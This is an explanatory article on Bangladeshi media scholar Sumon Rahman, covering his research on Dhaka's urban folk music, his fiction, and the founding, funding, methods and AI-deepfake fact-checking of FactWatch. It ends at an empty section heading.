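# Sumon Rahman: Media Scholar and Founder of FactWatch Bangladesh

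## Who is Sumon Rahman, and what did he study and teach before FactWatch?

Din Mohammad Sumon Rahman, known as Sumon Rahman, is a Bangladeshi media scholar, poet and short-story writer. He is a professor of media studies and journalism at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh (ULAB), a private non-profit university in Dhaka. He is also the founding editor of FactWatch, a fact-checking outlet that opened at the university in November 2017 and now checks AI-generated images and videos as well. He began fact-checking in his late forties, after earning two degrees in philosophy and a doctorate on popular music among Dhaka's poor, and publishing five books.

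Three terms from Rahman's later work need defining first. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Disinformation is misinformation that someone makes or spreads to deceive. Media information literacy is the skill of finding, judging and using information from news and social media.

### Education

Rahman was born in 1970 and comes from Bhairab, in Kishoreganj district, according to the bookseller Pathak Shamabesh's author's note for his 2024 book, *Migration of Metaphors*. He took a BA and an MA in philosophy at Jahangirnagar University and a master's degree in development studies at BRAC University. An older ULAB staff profile lists all three degrees without years.

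From 2006 to 2009 he held a graduate research fellowship at the National University of Singapore, which covered his tuition and living costs. It is unclear whether he took a degree there. University Press Limited's author page, *Sumon Rahman*, lists South Asian Studies as his subject in Singapore but gives no qualification, and ULAB lists none. *Niroporadh Ghum Goes to Commonwealth*, a 2016 profile in the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star, describes him as a former teaching assistant in Singapore who had taught philosophy and South Asian Studies.

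Rahman went to the University of Queensland in Australia on a second fellowship, from 2010 to 2013, for a PhD in cultural studies, which examines what popular media and everyday taste reveal about class and power. He defended his thesis, "Popular Music, Reality Television and the Cultural Identity of the Urban Poor in Dhaka", in 2013. His mentor was Graeme Turner, who had argued in a 2010 book that putting ordinary people on television does little to change who holds power over the media. Rahman had done some of the research before starting the doctorate. *Unruly Puppets* (Rahman, 2021), an article taken mostly from one chapter of the thesis, dates his fieldwork to between June 2008 and January 2009, during his Singapore fellowship.

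### Music and the urban poor

Rahman published three English-language articles from this research in 2013 and 2014 under the name Din Mohammad, so they are not listed under "Rahman". *Migration of metaphors* (Mohammad, 2013) appeared in a journal of migration and culture. A second article that year was about the clash of class tastes in music videos, and the 2014 article was about the exchange between folk tradition and city life.

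Their common subject is "urban folk", a hybrid music that has developed in Dhaka since the 1980s. Its melodies borrow from traditional folk tunes, and its lyrics often deal with the lives of the city's poor. Rahman says nearly half of Dhaka's people live in slums, in squatter settlements or on the urban fringe. In 2021, he restated the 2014 article's argument that these people, though few had much money, were so numerous that they bought enough music to change what the industry produced once cheap cassettes and players arrived. He gives no sales figures there, and says only that urban folk's growing market share "apparently" indicates that the cassette business reorganized around poor customers.

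The fullest account of what Rahman found in the songs is Sharif's (2024) review of the 2024 book *Migration of Metaphors*, which shares its main title with one of the 2013 articles. In Bengali folk song, the river and the boat have long stood for human life on earth. Sharif explains that in urban folk songs the bus takes their place. The singers and their listeners had left villages for a city where the bus was part of daily life, and the title refers to how the old image moved with them and changed.

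Rahman interprets the music videos as a conflict between classes. In his view, educated middle-class producers made videos that pushed their own taste on the classes below them. Poor producers responded indirectly, with videos whose characters are passive and follow strict moral standards, which gave the middle class little reason to feel superior. According to Sharif, Rahman calls this "ideological warfare", a phrase he also uses in the subtitle of his 2013 article on the videos.

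Rahman's most detailed case is *Tin Chaka* ("Three-Wheeler"), a singing contest for rickshaw-pullers and other three-wheeler drivers that the private channel ATN Bangla broadcast in 2008. He sat in on auditions, recordings, press conferences and some production meetings, visited contestants where they lived and worked, and went regularly to Korail, a Dhaka slum, to see how people there responded to the programme. Since he interviewed and photographed everybody but nothing appeared in print, the contestants decided that he was an "unpublished journalist". He thinks this helped, because the producer saw him as safe and the singers saw him as no more powerful than they were.

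The contest began as a small business. A media broker whom Rahman calls Shishir, whose late brother had pulled a rickshaw, charged singers 35 taka (about half a US dollar) to enter, pasted posters on rickshaws and hoped to sell a CD of the best voices at Eid. Then an ATN Bangla journalist, Munni Saha, covered the first auditions, and the channel became a partner. Square Group, a large company, agreed to sponsor the show for 20 times the amount in Shishir's original bid, which had been rejected. The show took the name of Square's "Magic" tooth powder, and its slogan changed from "Sing with a free voice" to "Sing loudly" to match the powder's advertisements. Shishir's company disappeared from the posters, and nobody invited him to the final.

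Rahman's argument rests mainly on how the show treated the songs. Most contestants had auditioned with urban folk. Those who got through submitted lists of songs they wanted to sing next, but the show's music educators struck out the urban folk numbers, told the singers that such "vulgar" songs would harm their careers, and proposed pop, film or traditional folk songs instead. They even removed some songs by Mamtaz, the country's best-known urban folk singer and a judge on the programme. Television thus accepted poor people as performers while excluding the music that had made them important as customers. Rahman reads this as the cultural elite using television, which it controlled, to renew a fight against urban folk that it had already lost in the record shops.

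Omar Ali, a rickshaw-puller in his mid-fifties, won. He gave up his rickshaw, moved to a better home and looked for stage work, but the bookings became fewer and the foreign concerts the organisers had promised never came. Two months after the final, he told Rahman he felt like a man who had set out by boat for a riverbank where fruit and meat were waiting, but had stopped in the middle of the river.

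There was no second season, and the people involved gave different explanations. The sponsor blamed the global recession. Saha, by then the show's producer, hinted that the sponsor was at fault, and Shishir's former partner pointed to the lack of competition between channels. Rahman argues that the show ended because it treated its singers as objects of charity. Poor viewers disliked this, and the contestants, the "unruly puppets" of his title, lobbied, quarrelled, looked for paid work and would not go on playing grateful recipients.

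Rahman reaches this conclusion partly by elimination, and that part of his argument is weak. Saha told him that the ratings were "very impressive" but gave no figure. Rahman reasons that if ratings were not the cause, and no other popular programme had stopped because of the recession, the cause must have been ideological. Yet he also reports that the show's popularity was already falling after the round of 20, and that the channel's owner responded by asking for more entertainment. A loss of audience would explain a good deal. His observations at Korail are better evidence for the charity argument. People there had followed the auditions keenly, lost interest as the contest went on, and mocked the finalists, one of whom was a neighbour. His conclusion that appearing on television gave the poor no lasting power over it is very close to Turner's, and he quotes his mentor in support.

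The book brought these strands together in 220 pages. According to ULAB's Center for Critical and Qualitative Studies, in *"Migration of Metaphor" Book Cover Unveiled* (2024), Rahman said at the Dhaka launch in February 2024 that the urban poor's dominance of the music market was surprising because many in the middle class believed the opposite. One chapter follows small Thursday-night gatherings where poor migrants sing and, according to Sharif, a postgraduate student at the University of Dhaka, nobody can tell performers from audience. Many of the musicians there follow the Bauls, wandering mystic singers whose beliefs mix several religions. They don't practise the stricter Baul rituals, which can draw attacks from fundamentalists, so they face doubts about whether they are real Bauls. Sharif praises the book for examining what people in the slums make and enjoy instead of listing the usual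 problems.

Rahman's other research covers related subjects. He wrote in Bangla about cheap books sold on the street, including the love letters printed in them, and about Himu, a character in Humayun Ahmed's novels. In 2019 he led a study for the charity WaterAid Bangladesh on how garment workers in Dhaka spend their free time and use media, and in 2024 he was lead author of a journal article on the same subject. According to ULAB's current profile, he also led a 2022 study of how newspapers reported on Rohingya refugees.

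Health is a second, smaller line of his work. In 2014 he had a fellowship to design a course that used films to teach public health. He co-wrote a 2017 study of delays in the care of Bangladeshi patients with tuberculosis outside the lungs. From 2017 to 2019 he was an international co-investigator on a £195,747 British grant for using community theatre to help sustain a palliative care project in Bangladesh. He later did postdoctoral research in health communication at the University of Liverpool, where he held a senior research fellowship from 2021 to 2024 on a project to widen care for depression around childbirth.

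### Poems, essays and stories

Rahman published poetry long before he published academic work. His first collection, *Jhijhit*, came out in 1994. In 2005 he edited an anthology on literature and blindness, which reached the bestseller list at that year's Ekushey book fair in Dhaka. *Goribi Omorota*, a book of seven stories, followed in 2008. His second book of poems, *Ceramicer Nijoswo Jhogra*, came out in 2008 according to The Daily Star, or 2009 according to ULAB. *Kanar Hatbazar*, from 2011, collects his essays on the city, popular culture and mass media, and is where his literary and scholarly work most plainly overlap. He has also regularly written opinion pieces for Bangladeshi newspapers.

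Rahman's widest recognition came from "Niroporadh Ghum" ("Innocent Sleep"), a short story he wrote in 2010. In 2016 the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize shortlisted it as one of 26 stories from nearly 4,000 entries. He was the first Bangladeshi to make the shortlist, though the prize was only four years old. He entered because a friend sent him the link. He submitted the story in Bangla, and the organisers found a translator.

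The story is about extrajudicial killing. Bangladeshi security forces have long used the word "crossfire" to explain the deaths of suspects, saying they were caught in an exchange of fire. Rahman told The Daily Star that his story shows "how the narrative of crossfire is produced". He said the people who help produce it are not wholly inhuman, and that their individual kindness sits uncannily inside the structure they serve. "There is no particular villain in my story," he said. He called it "somewhat inspired" by events in the country and what he described as a culture of fear. On this account, decent people can each contribute to an official falsehood without a liar directing them. He did not connect the story with fact-checking in that interview, and FactWatch did not yet exist.

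A collection with the same title followed in 2018 and won that year's book award from Prothom Alo, a leading Bangla daily. Rahman had also told The Daily Star that he was planning a novel, but ULAB's list of his books up to 2024 doesn't include one.

### Posts at ULAB

Rahman joined ULAB as associate professor of media studies and journalism in 2013, the year he defended his thesis. ULAB says he has more than 20 years of experience teaching philosophy, South Asian Studies and media studies in Bangladesh and Singapore, which would put his first classes in the 1990s, but it does not name the Bangladeshi institutions where he taught before 2013. He valued the job partly for its research funding, which he told The Daily Star had "come very much in handy". In 2017 ULAB promoted him to professor and made him director of its Office of Faculty Research, and FactWatch opened that November.

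Rahman was director of the Center for Critical and Qualitative Studies (CQS), the ULAB research centre that runs FactWatch, by July 2021, when *Unruly Puppets* was published with an author's note giving him that title. ULAB calls him the centre's founding director. He is now also head of the Department of Media Studies and Journalism and dean of the School of Social Sciences, but ULAB gives no starting date for either post. He probably took them up after becoming director of CQS, because an undated FactWatch biography lists him as running both the research office and CQS and mentions no deanship. ULAB's *CQS Team Members* page lists him as dean and head of department, and the research office as a past post. He held all three current posts when ULAB last updated his profile, which includes a grant for 2025–2026. Outside the university, he has sat on the executive committees of the Bangla Academy,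 the national body for Bengali language and literature, and of the Bangladesh National Museum.

ULAB's two profiles also list different interests for him. The older one, which dates from 2018 at the earliest, lists popular culture, critical and cultural studies, celebrity studies, health communication and urban studies. The current one lists only popular culture, health communication and misinformation studies.

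## How was FactWatch founded, and how did it grow?

FactWatch began on 1 November 2017 as a teaching project of ULAB's journalism department. The department wanted students to learn about misinformation by investigating real rumours, and it hoped to train fact-checkers who would go on to lead the work in Bangladeshi newsrooms. The American Center, the US Embassy's cultural centre in Dhaka, funded the project. ULAB lists Rahman as leader of the project, "Setting up a Fact-Check Center at ULAB", and puts the grant at $23,047 for 2017–2018. Bangla Tribune's *News fact-checking now in Bangladesh* (2018) gave the sum as $25,000, probably a rounded figure.

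FactWatch launched publicly seven months later, on 5 June 2018, when Julie Nickles, a cultural affairs officer at the US Embassy, and Zafar Sobhan, editor of the Dhaka Tribune, unveiled its website on the ULAB campus. Bangla Tribune called it the first organisation of its kind in Bangladesh, and even in South Asia. FactWatch now makes a narrower claim in the Bangla text of its *About Us*, describing itself as the only Bangladeshi fact-checker that started in 2017 and is still working.

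Rahman told Bangla Tribune that the team would check mainstream news and what people shared on Facebook and other sites, and that anyone could send in a claim for free. He acknowledged that the team could not yet check the mainstream media's investigative stories.

### Rahman's part in the founding

The earliest accounts of FactWatch describe Rahman as an adviser, while later ones call him its founding editor. On an early, undated web page, ULAB named Md. Aminul Islam, an adjunct teacher in the department, as FactWatch's coordinator. It listed Rahman as one of four professors on an advisory body, along with the vice-chancellor, the pro vice-chancellor and the head of department. In June 2018, Bangla Tribune also described him as the professor who "advises" the team.

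By August 2020, Rahman was applying for international accreditation on FactWatch's behalf. The following year, The Daily Star's *ULAB's FactWatch becomes Bangladesh's first verified signatory of the IFCN* called him founding editor. ULAB's *FactWatch participated in 'Global Fact 9' summit at Norway*, about a conference he attended in Oslo in June 2022, called him "founder and editor". In its introduction to an interview with him, the digital-rights group Bytes for All credited him with leading the initiative from the beginning.

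The grant is the best evidence for calling Rahman the founder. He led the project that paid for setting up the centre, so the title is fair even if colleagues shared the work. "Founding editor" is harder to establish, because it implies that he ran the editing from the first day, and Islam's title suggests that someone else handled the daily work at the start. It is unclear when Rahman took over as editor.

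### How FactWatch checks a claim

At the launch, Rahman gave an example of the team's early work. Pictures of an elderly woman had spread on Facebook with the story that her son, a Bangladeshi civil servant, had abandoned her at a railway station. The team traced the image to an old people's home in India and found that it came from Shutterstock, an American stock photo company. Rahman mentioned social media, Google's search engine and "different software", but did not say which tool had found it.

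FactWatch has since described its procedure in its *Method of Work*. Fact-checkers propose claims, and the assistant editor and the founding editor make the final choice. They consider whether a claim matters to the public, how many people it could affect, how hard it is for readers to judge for themselves, and whether it might do harm if unanswered. Shuvashish Das Ray Dip, a FactWatch fact-checker, said in Dhaka Tribune's *The battle against misinformation* (2025) that likely harm comes first. The team also looks for viral claims that people believe. The railway story would easily qualify, since it was already viral and accused a public servant of cruelty.

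The checker then saves screenshots and links showing where the claim appeared, and looks for its origin. For a photograph, this usually means a reverse image search, which finds other copies of the picture through a service such as Google or TinEye. Dip reasons that if the same picture was online earlier, from a different place, it cannot show today's event. For videos, the team uses a plug-in called InVID. If searching is not enough, the checker contacts the person or agency the claim came from.

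One fact-checker writes the report, even when several people did the research, and proposes a rating. The assistant editor checks the sources and does further research if something important seems to be missing. Editors and researchers then discuss the rating. FactWatch says the evidence usually settles it, but describes two ways of resolving disagreements without explaining when it uses each. Either the founding editor, the lead researcher and the assistant editor discuss the rating and decide, or the fact-checkers vote. The founding editor gives final approval before the report goes online.

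FactWatch uses seven ratings: True, False, Partly False, Altered, Missing Context, Satire and Unverified. "False" covers, among other things, a genuine picture presented as proof of an unrelated event, so the photograph in the railway story would now get that rating. "Missing Context" covers cases such as a clip that cuts off a speaker's sentence "I support that candidate if..." before the "if".

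If new evidence turns up after publication, the team checks it, corrects the report where necessary and tells readers what changed. FactWatch said in 2022 that it had corrected a few articles this way. No reader had asked for a correction in the six months before that statement, or in the six months before FactWatch first applied for accreditation in 2020. This is weak evidence of accuracy, since readers may have noticed errors without reporting them.

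The weakest part of FactWatch's method is its choice of authorities. It accepts established news media, news agencies and the responsible officials as proof, and does not decide a case until it has a source of that kind. Yet Rahman said at the launch that the team would check mainstream news too, and FactWatch's own list of common problems in 2021 includes journalists copying stories without verifying the sources. The rule does no harm when a stock photograph settles the matter, but it is less safe when the newspaper or official made the mistake.

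### Accreditation in 2021

On 15 August 2020 Rahman applied to the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), a body at the Poynter Institute in the United States that assesses fact-checkers against a published code. *Fact Watch* (2021), the IFCN's file on that application, describes a small operation with a director who was also its editor, an assistant editor, a lead researcher and a technical adviser. Each semester FactWatch took on two to four undergraduate interns, who checked facts, made videos or designed graphics, and some stayed on afterwards. It had a gap in publishing in May 2020 because staff had caught COVID-19.

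The IFCN's assessor, Dinah Fariya, replied on 31 January 2021 and asked for several changes. FactWatch required its staff to be politically neutral, but it had not explained how it enforced this policy or what happened to anyone who broke it. Fariya had checked key staff's social media accounts and found no breach. FactWatch added a passage on screening staff, training them and reviewing ethics every quarter. Fariya accepted this, though the approval contains nothing about penalties.

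FactWatch also had to state, by job title, who controlled editorial decisions. It had to list what it could not check, and it now excludes trivial slips, obvious jokes, predictions, opinions, miracles, conspiracy theories and religious claims that need specialist knowledge. Fariya also asked whether FactWatch would answer every complaint, and it promised to reply to all but the plainly frivolous ones.

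Fariya's remaining request was about politically sensitive claims. FactWatch replied in its *Additional explanation on 5.1* that it did not check what Bangladeshi politicians said in campaign or party speeches. It might check statements they made on behalf of a constituency or public office, if these concerned policy or had a practical effect on the public. It also covered false claims about politicians, such as invented quotations and doctored photographs.

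In the same reply, FactWatch pointed out that it worked under the Digital Security Act, which the authorities had used to arrest journalists for defamation without a warrant. It did not give the law as the reason for the rule, but the rule does keep a small university team away from many of the statements most likely to bring it into conflict with a party. The rule is also a considerable limitation, because politicians make many of their claims to voters in these speeches. At its 2018 launch, FactWatch had planned to analyse politicians' statements and had mentioned no such limit.

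FactWatch listed five recent checks to show that it was even-handed. One concerned a picture said to show Rumeen Farhana, of the opposition Bangladesh Nationalist Party, jumping the queue for a coronavirus vaccine. Another asked whether the health minister, Zahid Maleque of the governing Awami League, had said that members of rival parties would be barred from receiving it. A third dealt with a story about a criminal that carried a photograph of a student leader with the same name. FactWatch picked these cases itself, so they show only that it had covered more than one side. Fariya took a random sample of its reports, which is better evidence, and found no sign that FactWatch favoured any party.

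Fariya approved the application on 16 February 2021. According to The Daily Star, the assessment covered 31 criteria, and FactWatch joined 85 active signatories around the world. FactWatch was the first signatory in Bangladesh and the second based at a university, after one at RMIT in Australia. Rahman called the result a "rare achievement" for a "student-run effort", though the application had described a core staff of four with a few interns.

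Rahman's research centre, CQS, had taken over FactWatch from the department by the time of the announcement. On its web page, ULAB's *FactWatch*, CQS dates the IFCN recognition to 2020, but that was the year of the application, and the approval came in 2021.

### What FactWatch told the IFCN about American money

FactWatch told the IFCN that the American Center was "a non-political entity" that had declared its commitment against misinformation. This description was incomplete at best, because an embassy's cultural centre belongs to a foreign government. FactWatch also said that the centre's support had ended in 2018 and that FactWatch had since become self-sustaining.

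The IFCN asks any applicant with money from a local or foreign state to explain publicly how it keeps the funder from influencing its findings. FactWatch answered "Not applicable". The timing partly supports that answer, because the IFCN's question about foreign support covered only the previous financial year. Fariya instead accepted it on the grounds that ULAB had no ties to the state or to politicians in Bangladesh, which did not address the American grant.

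The issue came up again when FactWatch applied for renewal in February 2022. According to the IFCN's *FactWatch* (2022), FactWatch was then working with several "civil society organizations", among them the American Center and USAID, the US government's aid agency. It again said it had no funding from any state and answered "Not applicable". Both statements can be true if the joint work brought in no money, but FactWatch did not explain the arrangement.

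### Meta's money and the growth of 2021

Facebook announced on 24 May 2021 that it was adding FactWatch and the news agency AFP to its third-party fact-checking programme, in which Meta, Facebook's owner, pays outside organisations to check posts. *Facebook adds AFP and Fact Watch to fact-checking program in Bangladesh* (Baig, 2021) reported that the Indian outlet Boom had been doing this work in Bangladesh since 2020. CQS's claim that FactWatch was the first organisation in Bangladesh to enter such a partnership is therefore right only for organisations based there. FactWatch's methods page mistakenly dates the partnership to 2020. Its 2022 application to the IFCN gives May 2021, as does Baig.

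FactWatch finds most of the rumours itself, though Facebook also gives it access to a pool of suspect posts picked out with the help of AI. The team investigates them in its usual way. When FactWatch rates a post false, Facebook sharply reduces the post's circulation and puts a warning on it and on similar posts. FactWatch cannot delete posts, but its verdicts can now affect what Facebook users beyond its own readers see.

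By February 2022, the team had grown from four core staff to nine, including a systems analyst, an office assistant, and full-time and part-time fact-checkers. FactWatch told the IFCN that it had published at least 40 fact-checking articles every month since June 2021.

CQS's figures for 2021 broadly fit this. It counted about 365 false or misleading claims, with a low of 7 debunked in May and a high of 49 in July. Forty a month from June to December makes 280, which leaves about 85 for the first five months, or 17 a month. The match is only approximate, because CQS counted claims and FactWatch counted articles. Output rose sevenfold from May, when the partnership began, to July. The new staff and a contract that requires a set number of articles each month are likelier causes than a wave of coronavirus rumours, which might explain one busy July but hardly eight months in a row at 40 or more.

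The most common kind of false claim that year was old material presented as evidence of a new event, like the picture in the railway story. Coronavirus was the most common topic, and media celebrities were the most frequent targets. Other rumours were about an attack on a religious community in Comilla, the war in Afghanistan and the sale of land on the moon. People mostly used still images to spread political falsehoods and videos to spread falsehoods that set religious communities against each other.

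### How independent is it of Meta?

FactWatch says that Facebook has no control over its operations or decisions. Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use* likewise states that Meta writes the rating guidelines but does not change fact-checkers' ratings. There is no evidence that Meta has ever interfered with a FactWatch verdict.

Its influence on the work is less direct. On 1 September 2021, three months into the contract, FactWatch revised its rating scale. It said that several of the old ratings had gone unused and that Facebook's scale seemed more logical. The contract also sets a monthly quota of articles. FactWatch can publish other work, such as interviews and longer explanatory pieces, outside the agreement.

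The public cannot see how much money is involved. When FactWatch sought renewal in 2022, Fariya asked it to publish the amount it received from each donor. FactWatch replied that a non-disclosure agreement with Meta prevented this and that it had given a rough estimate instead, and the IFCN granted a waiver. Fariya also asked for a public explanation of the Facebook programme and a link for sending complaints to the IFCN. She approved the renewal on 1 May 2022, after FactWatch had added both. The waiver leaves a gap in a system that depends on openness about funding, since Meta was the only current outside funder that FactWatch named.

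Vinhas and Bastos found similar pressures elsewhere. For *The WEIRD Governance of Fact-Checking*, they interviewed 37 experts from 35 fact-checking organisations in 27 countries, focusing mainly on those outside the rich Western democracies. They found that fact-checkers had moved from holding politicians to account towards moderating content, and increasingly prioritised viral posts. FactWatch fits the pattern, but Meta can't be the whole explanation, because the rule against checking party speeches was in place by February 2021, three months before the partnership.

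FactWatch's political checks had readers among both supporters and critics of the government. In 2022, FactWatch told the IFCN about a rumour that the United States had refused entry to Bangladesh's state minister for information technology. FactWatch found the rumour to be false, and both groups shared its report.

### FactWatch after Meta's decision of 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Meta's *How fact-checking works*, updated that April, said that the company still used professional fact-checkers in the rest of the world but would later expand Community Notes to other countries. According to Dhaka Tribune, FactWatch was still a partner in February 2025 and was checking Bangla content under its contract.

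It is unclear whether the contract is still in force in late 2026. The latest evidence is *FactWatch*, a profile dated 21 January 2026 by Media Bias Fact Check, an American website that rates news sources. The profile lists Facebook among FactWatch's funders, but it also lists the American Center, whose original grant ended in 2018, so the list may be partly out of date.

FactWatch's IFCN badge, issued on 11 July 2022, expired a year later, but FactWatch has probably renewed it since. Meta required its partners in countries like Bangladesh to hold IFCN certification in 2025, when FactWatch was one of them, and Media Bias Fact Check called FactWatch a signatory in January 2026. However, an undated copy of the IFCN's site still marks the badge as expired.

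The Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact* drew on seven other fact-checking organisations, all outside the United States, that were already preparing for Meta's programme to end. Francisco (2026), in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, reported that the Mongolian Fact-Checking Center, which had relied on Meta for most of its revenue, felt the pullback directly. FactWatch has one advantage over such organisations because it belongs to a university and borrows resources from its journalism department. It kept going between the end of the American grant and the start of Meta's payments, but it had four core staff then and debunked only seven claims in the month the payments began.

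If FactWatch lost Meta's funding, it could probably sustain its teaching more easily than its daily fact-checking. By August 2020 FactWatch had designed a university course on fact-checking in journalism, and the University Grants Commission, which regulates Bangladeshi universities, had approved it. FactWatch also runs workshops for students and community programmes on rumours.

In the interview introduced in Bytes for All's *On online misinformation, disinformation and hate content*, which dates from after the Facebook partnership began, Rahman argued that fact-checking was becoming a mainstream practice rather than an occasional exercise in some corner of a newspaper. The growth of Rumor Scanner, another Bangladeshi fact-checker, supports him. It started during the pandemic with six people, and told Dhaka Tribune that it had 20 by early 2025 and had published 2,669 articles in 2024. Mainstream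 outlets republished its findings, though sometimes under misleading headlines.

Newsrooms have been slower to take up the work than his remark implies. In September 2026, the news site bdnews24.com covered a fact-checking event in Bangladesh in *ফ্যাক্টফেস্ট ২০২৬* ("FactFest 2026"). In the headline, it described a funding crisis and the distance between fact-checkers and the news media as a "big challenge".

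## How did FactWatch come to check AI-generated content, and what has Rahman said?

The visuals FactWatch checked used to be based on real material, usually old pictures with new captions or genuine clips that someone had edited. Rahman sent the IFCN ten sample checks in February 2022. One dealt with a year-old video of a clash between supporters of the two main parties, another with a doctored picture carrying an anti-government slogan, and a third with an altered video of a speech by Khaleda Zia, a former prime minister. *Mapping Social Media Misinformation in Bangladesh* (Zadid, Imtiaz and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 1,000 fact-checked Bangla posts from FactWatch's dataset. Over a third were internet rumours, and altered images and videos were another main category.

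Reverse image search works well on reused pictures because there is an earlier copy to find. A newly generated picture has no earlier copy, so the search finds nothing, or only other posts of the same fake. An empty result doesn't prove that a picture is fake, because a new, real photograph would produce one too.

The checker then has to find signs of AI in the picture itself. Some are visible, such as a hand that isn't attached to anyone. Detection software estimates how likely it is that AI made the file. Some AI companies also mark what their models produce, which can be the best evidence. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project at the University of Hong Kong, used such marks to identify a clip from Veo, Google's video generator. The clip had a Veo logo in the corner, but anyone can paste a logo onto a real video. The team found more convincing evidence through a reverse image search,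 where Google's own image information labelled the clip "Made with Google AI". The lack of this label proves little, since other companies' generators don't add Google's mark.

It is unclear when FactWatch first checked AI-generated content. Its earliest dated finding on such content is from June 2025, but it may well have had earlier cases, because other fact-checkers in Bangladesh were already dealing with deepfakes. A deepfake is a video, image or audio clip made or altered with AI to show a real person doing or saying something they did not. BOOM's Bangladesh team checked several deepfake videos in 2023. Two more, from before the January 2024 election, seemed to show the independent candidates Beauty Begum and Abdullah Nahid Nigar withdrawing and backing someone else. Their makers had animated still photographs and added computer-generated voices.

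Those two videos were exceptions. Aman, writing for the Bangladeshi fact-checking and research outlet Dismislab, found that AI disinformation was not widespread in that election. The 15 senior journalists Kamruzzaman interviewed for *A Study on Fact-Checking and Challenges to Combating Disinformation* (2024) had not seen AI disinformation do serious harm.

### Campaign videos in June 2025

By mid-2025 Bangladesh was preparing for the election held in February 2026. A mass uprising had toppled the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, in 2024, and an interim government under Muhammad Yunus was running the country until the vote.

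On 28 June 2025 FactWatch reported that people were making AI videos for and against political parties and spreading them on Facebook and TikTok. According to BSS's *Rumors being spread against political parties through AI made videos* (2025), some videos attacked the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP) or the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami. Others opposed holding the election, showed unrest, or promoted a particular party. FactWatch named Veo 3 and text-to-speech software among the tools.

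This finding was about a trend, and BSS, the state news agency, did not say how many videos there were or how FactWatch had recognised them. But Dismislab's research makes the finding credible. In *AI-generated videos burst into political campaign amid surge in election misinformation*, Das described a shift in the same quarter from AI images to campaign videos made with Veo 3. According to Dhaka Tribune's *AI-generated videos stir political storm ahead of Bangladesh elections*, Jamaat supporters started the trend, and supporters of the BNP, the new National Citizen Party and Hasina's Awami League took it up. Dismislab examined 70 of the videos and counted more than 23 million views.

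FactWatch called the videos deepfakes, but many of those Dismislab studied showed people who did not exist. In *GenAI Storms Bangladesh’s Pre-Election Campaigns*, Toma describes a woman with shopping bags who tells a street interviewer that she will vote for Jamaat. Her clothes and the vermilion in her hair parting suggest that she is Hindu, which makes her an unexpected supporter of an Islamic party. When a deepfake shows a politician, a fact-checker can look for the original footage or call the politician's office, but neither exists for an invented shopper. Her voting intention is neither true nor false, and the video deceives viewers by presenting her as a real voter.

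### The Hadi shooting

On 12 December 2025, a gunman in Dhaka shot Sharif Osman Hadi, a prospective independent candidate and the spokesperson of Inqilab Mancha, a group formed by people from the 2024 uprising. Hadi later died. By 15 December, FactWatch had checked a batch of fakes about the attack, according to DigiBangla Tech's *Fake Feeds Flood Social Media After Sharif Osman Hadi Shooting, Says FactWatch* (2025).

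The most inflammatory was a picture that appeared to show Shadik Kayem, vice-president of Dhaka University's central students' union, having tea with Faisal Karim Masud, a suspect in the shooting. FactWatch concluded that the whole image was AI-generated. DigiBangla Tech reported this conclusion but not the evidence behind it, so it is hard to judge how firm the conclusion was.

FactWatch's reasons for two other verdicts are known. The first concerned a photograph of an unmasked man. Facebook users presented it as a CCTV image of the attacker and said he was the younger brother of Hadi's friend. FactWatch ran the photograph through several detection tools, which indicated that AI had made it. Agreement between tools supports the verdict, but different tools can make the same mistakes. The second concerned a six-second video said to show the attacker's arrest on a train to Sylhet. In it, a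 hand with no person attached held the suspect. This is stronger evidence than the tools' results, because a camera would not normally record that.

Other fact-checkers have been more cautious about images. The British organisation Full Fact checked two pictures that news outlets had used to illustrate an earthquake in Afghanistan. Google's image search flagged both as made with Google's AI, and an expert thought they were probably AI-generated. Full Fact still warned, in *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets*, that it was difficult to be certain about any given image.

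FactWatch had stronger evidence against the fake "photo cards" that spread after the shooting. Bangladeshi news outlets post photo cards on Facebook, each with a picture, a headline and the outlet's logo. One fake card in the name of the broadcaster RTV quoted Dhaka's police commissioner as linking the attackers to Jamaat and its student wing, Shibir. FactWatch found the genuine RTV card, which had the same picture but a different headline. The police had also called the viral version fake. The BNP politician Ruhul Kabir Rizvi had already cited the fake card at a public event, and he later expressed regret for what he called an "unintentional mistake".

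The RTV card therefore had a documented effect on a senior politician, but the evidence for the Kayem picture's influence is thinner. Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) claimed that the picture would greatly influence the election, but offered no polling or voting data.

The Hadi case also showed that FactWatch's practice of accepting established news media as proof could lead it to accept a fake image. When police arrested suspects in the murder, Bangladeshi news outlets illustrated their reports with an AI-generated photograph. Tabassum, also of Dismislab, identified it as AI-generated using Google's SynthID tool, which detects an invisible watermark in images from Google's models.

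### The police beating video

The third case, from May 2026, combined AI with the old trick of reusing a real event. A Facebook video showed a man in police uniform beating someone lying in the street. The caption claimed the victim was a journalist whom police had attacked for photographing a clash between students.

FactWatch first noticed that the victim's face in the video looked distorted and that two women running in the background moved unnaturally. The team then ran the video through Deepfake-o-Meter, which uses several detectors, each giving a probability that AI made or altered the file. BSS's *AI video used to falsely claim police beating of photojournalist* (2026) reports a "high probability" that the video was AI-generated but gives no figure. When the Indian outlet The Quint tested a video of a border-force officer, five of the detectors each gave a probability above 90%, according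 to its report *Video of BSF IG Admitting Failure in Counter-Terrorism Operations Is Deepfake*.

FactWatch also ran a reverse image search on still frames from the video and found a Daily Campus report from 12 February 2023, headlined "Police beat journalist for taking photos of student clashes". The photograph in the report showed the same location and clothing as the video. FactWatch concluded that someone had used the photograph to generate the video, and rated the posts distorted and misleading. It also found no recent news of police beating a photojournalist.

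This is the best supported of FactWatch's AI verdicts. The search showed that the scene was three years old, but it did not by itself prove that AI was involved, because genuine footage of the 2023 beating would also have matched the photograph. The evidence for AI is the odd movements, the face and the detector's result. Even if the detector was wrong, the posts were misleading if they presented the beating as new. But The Daily Campus reported that police did beat a journalist in 2023, so calling the story simply false would also be misleading.

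### How much of the problem is AI?

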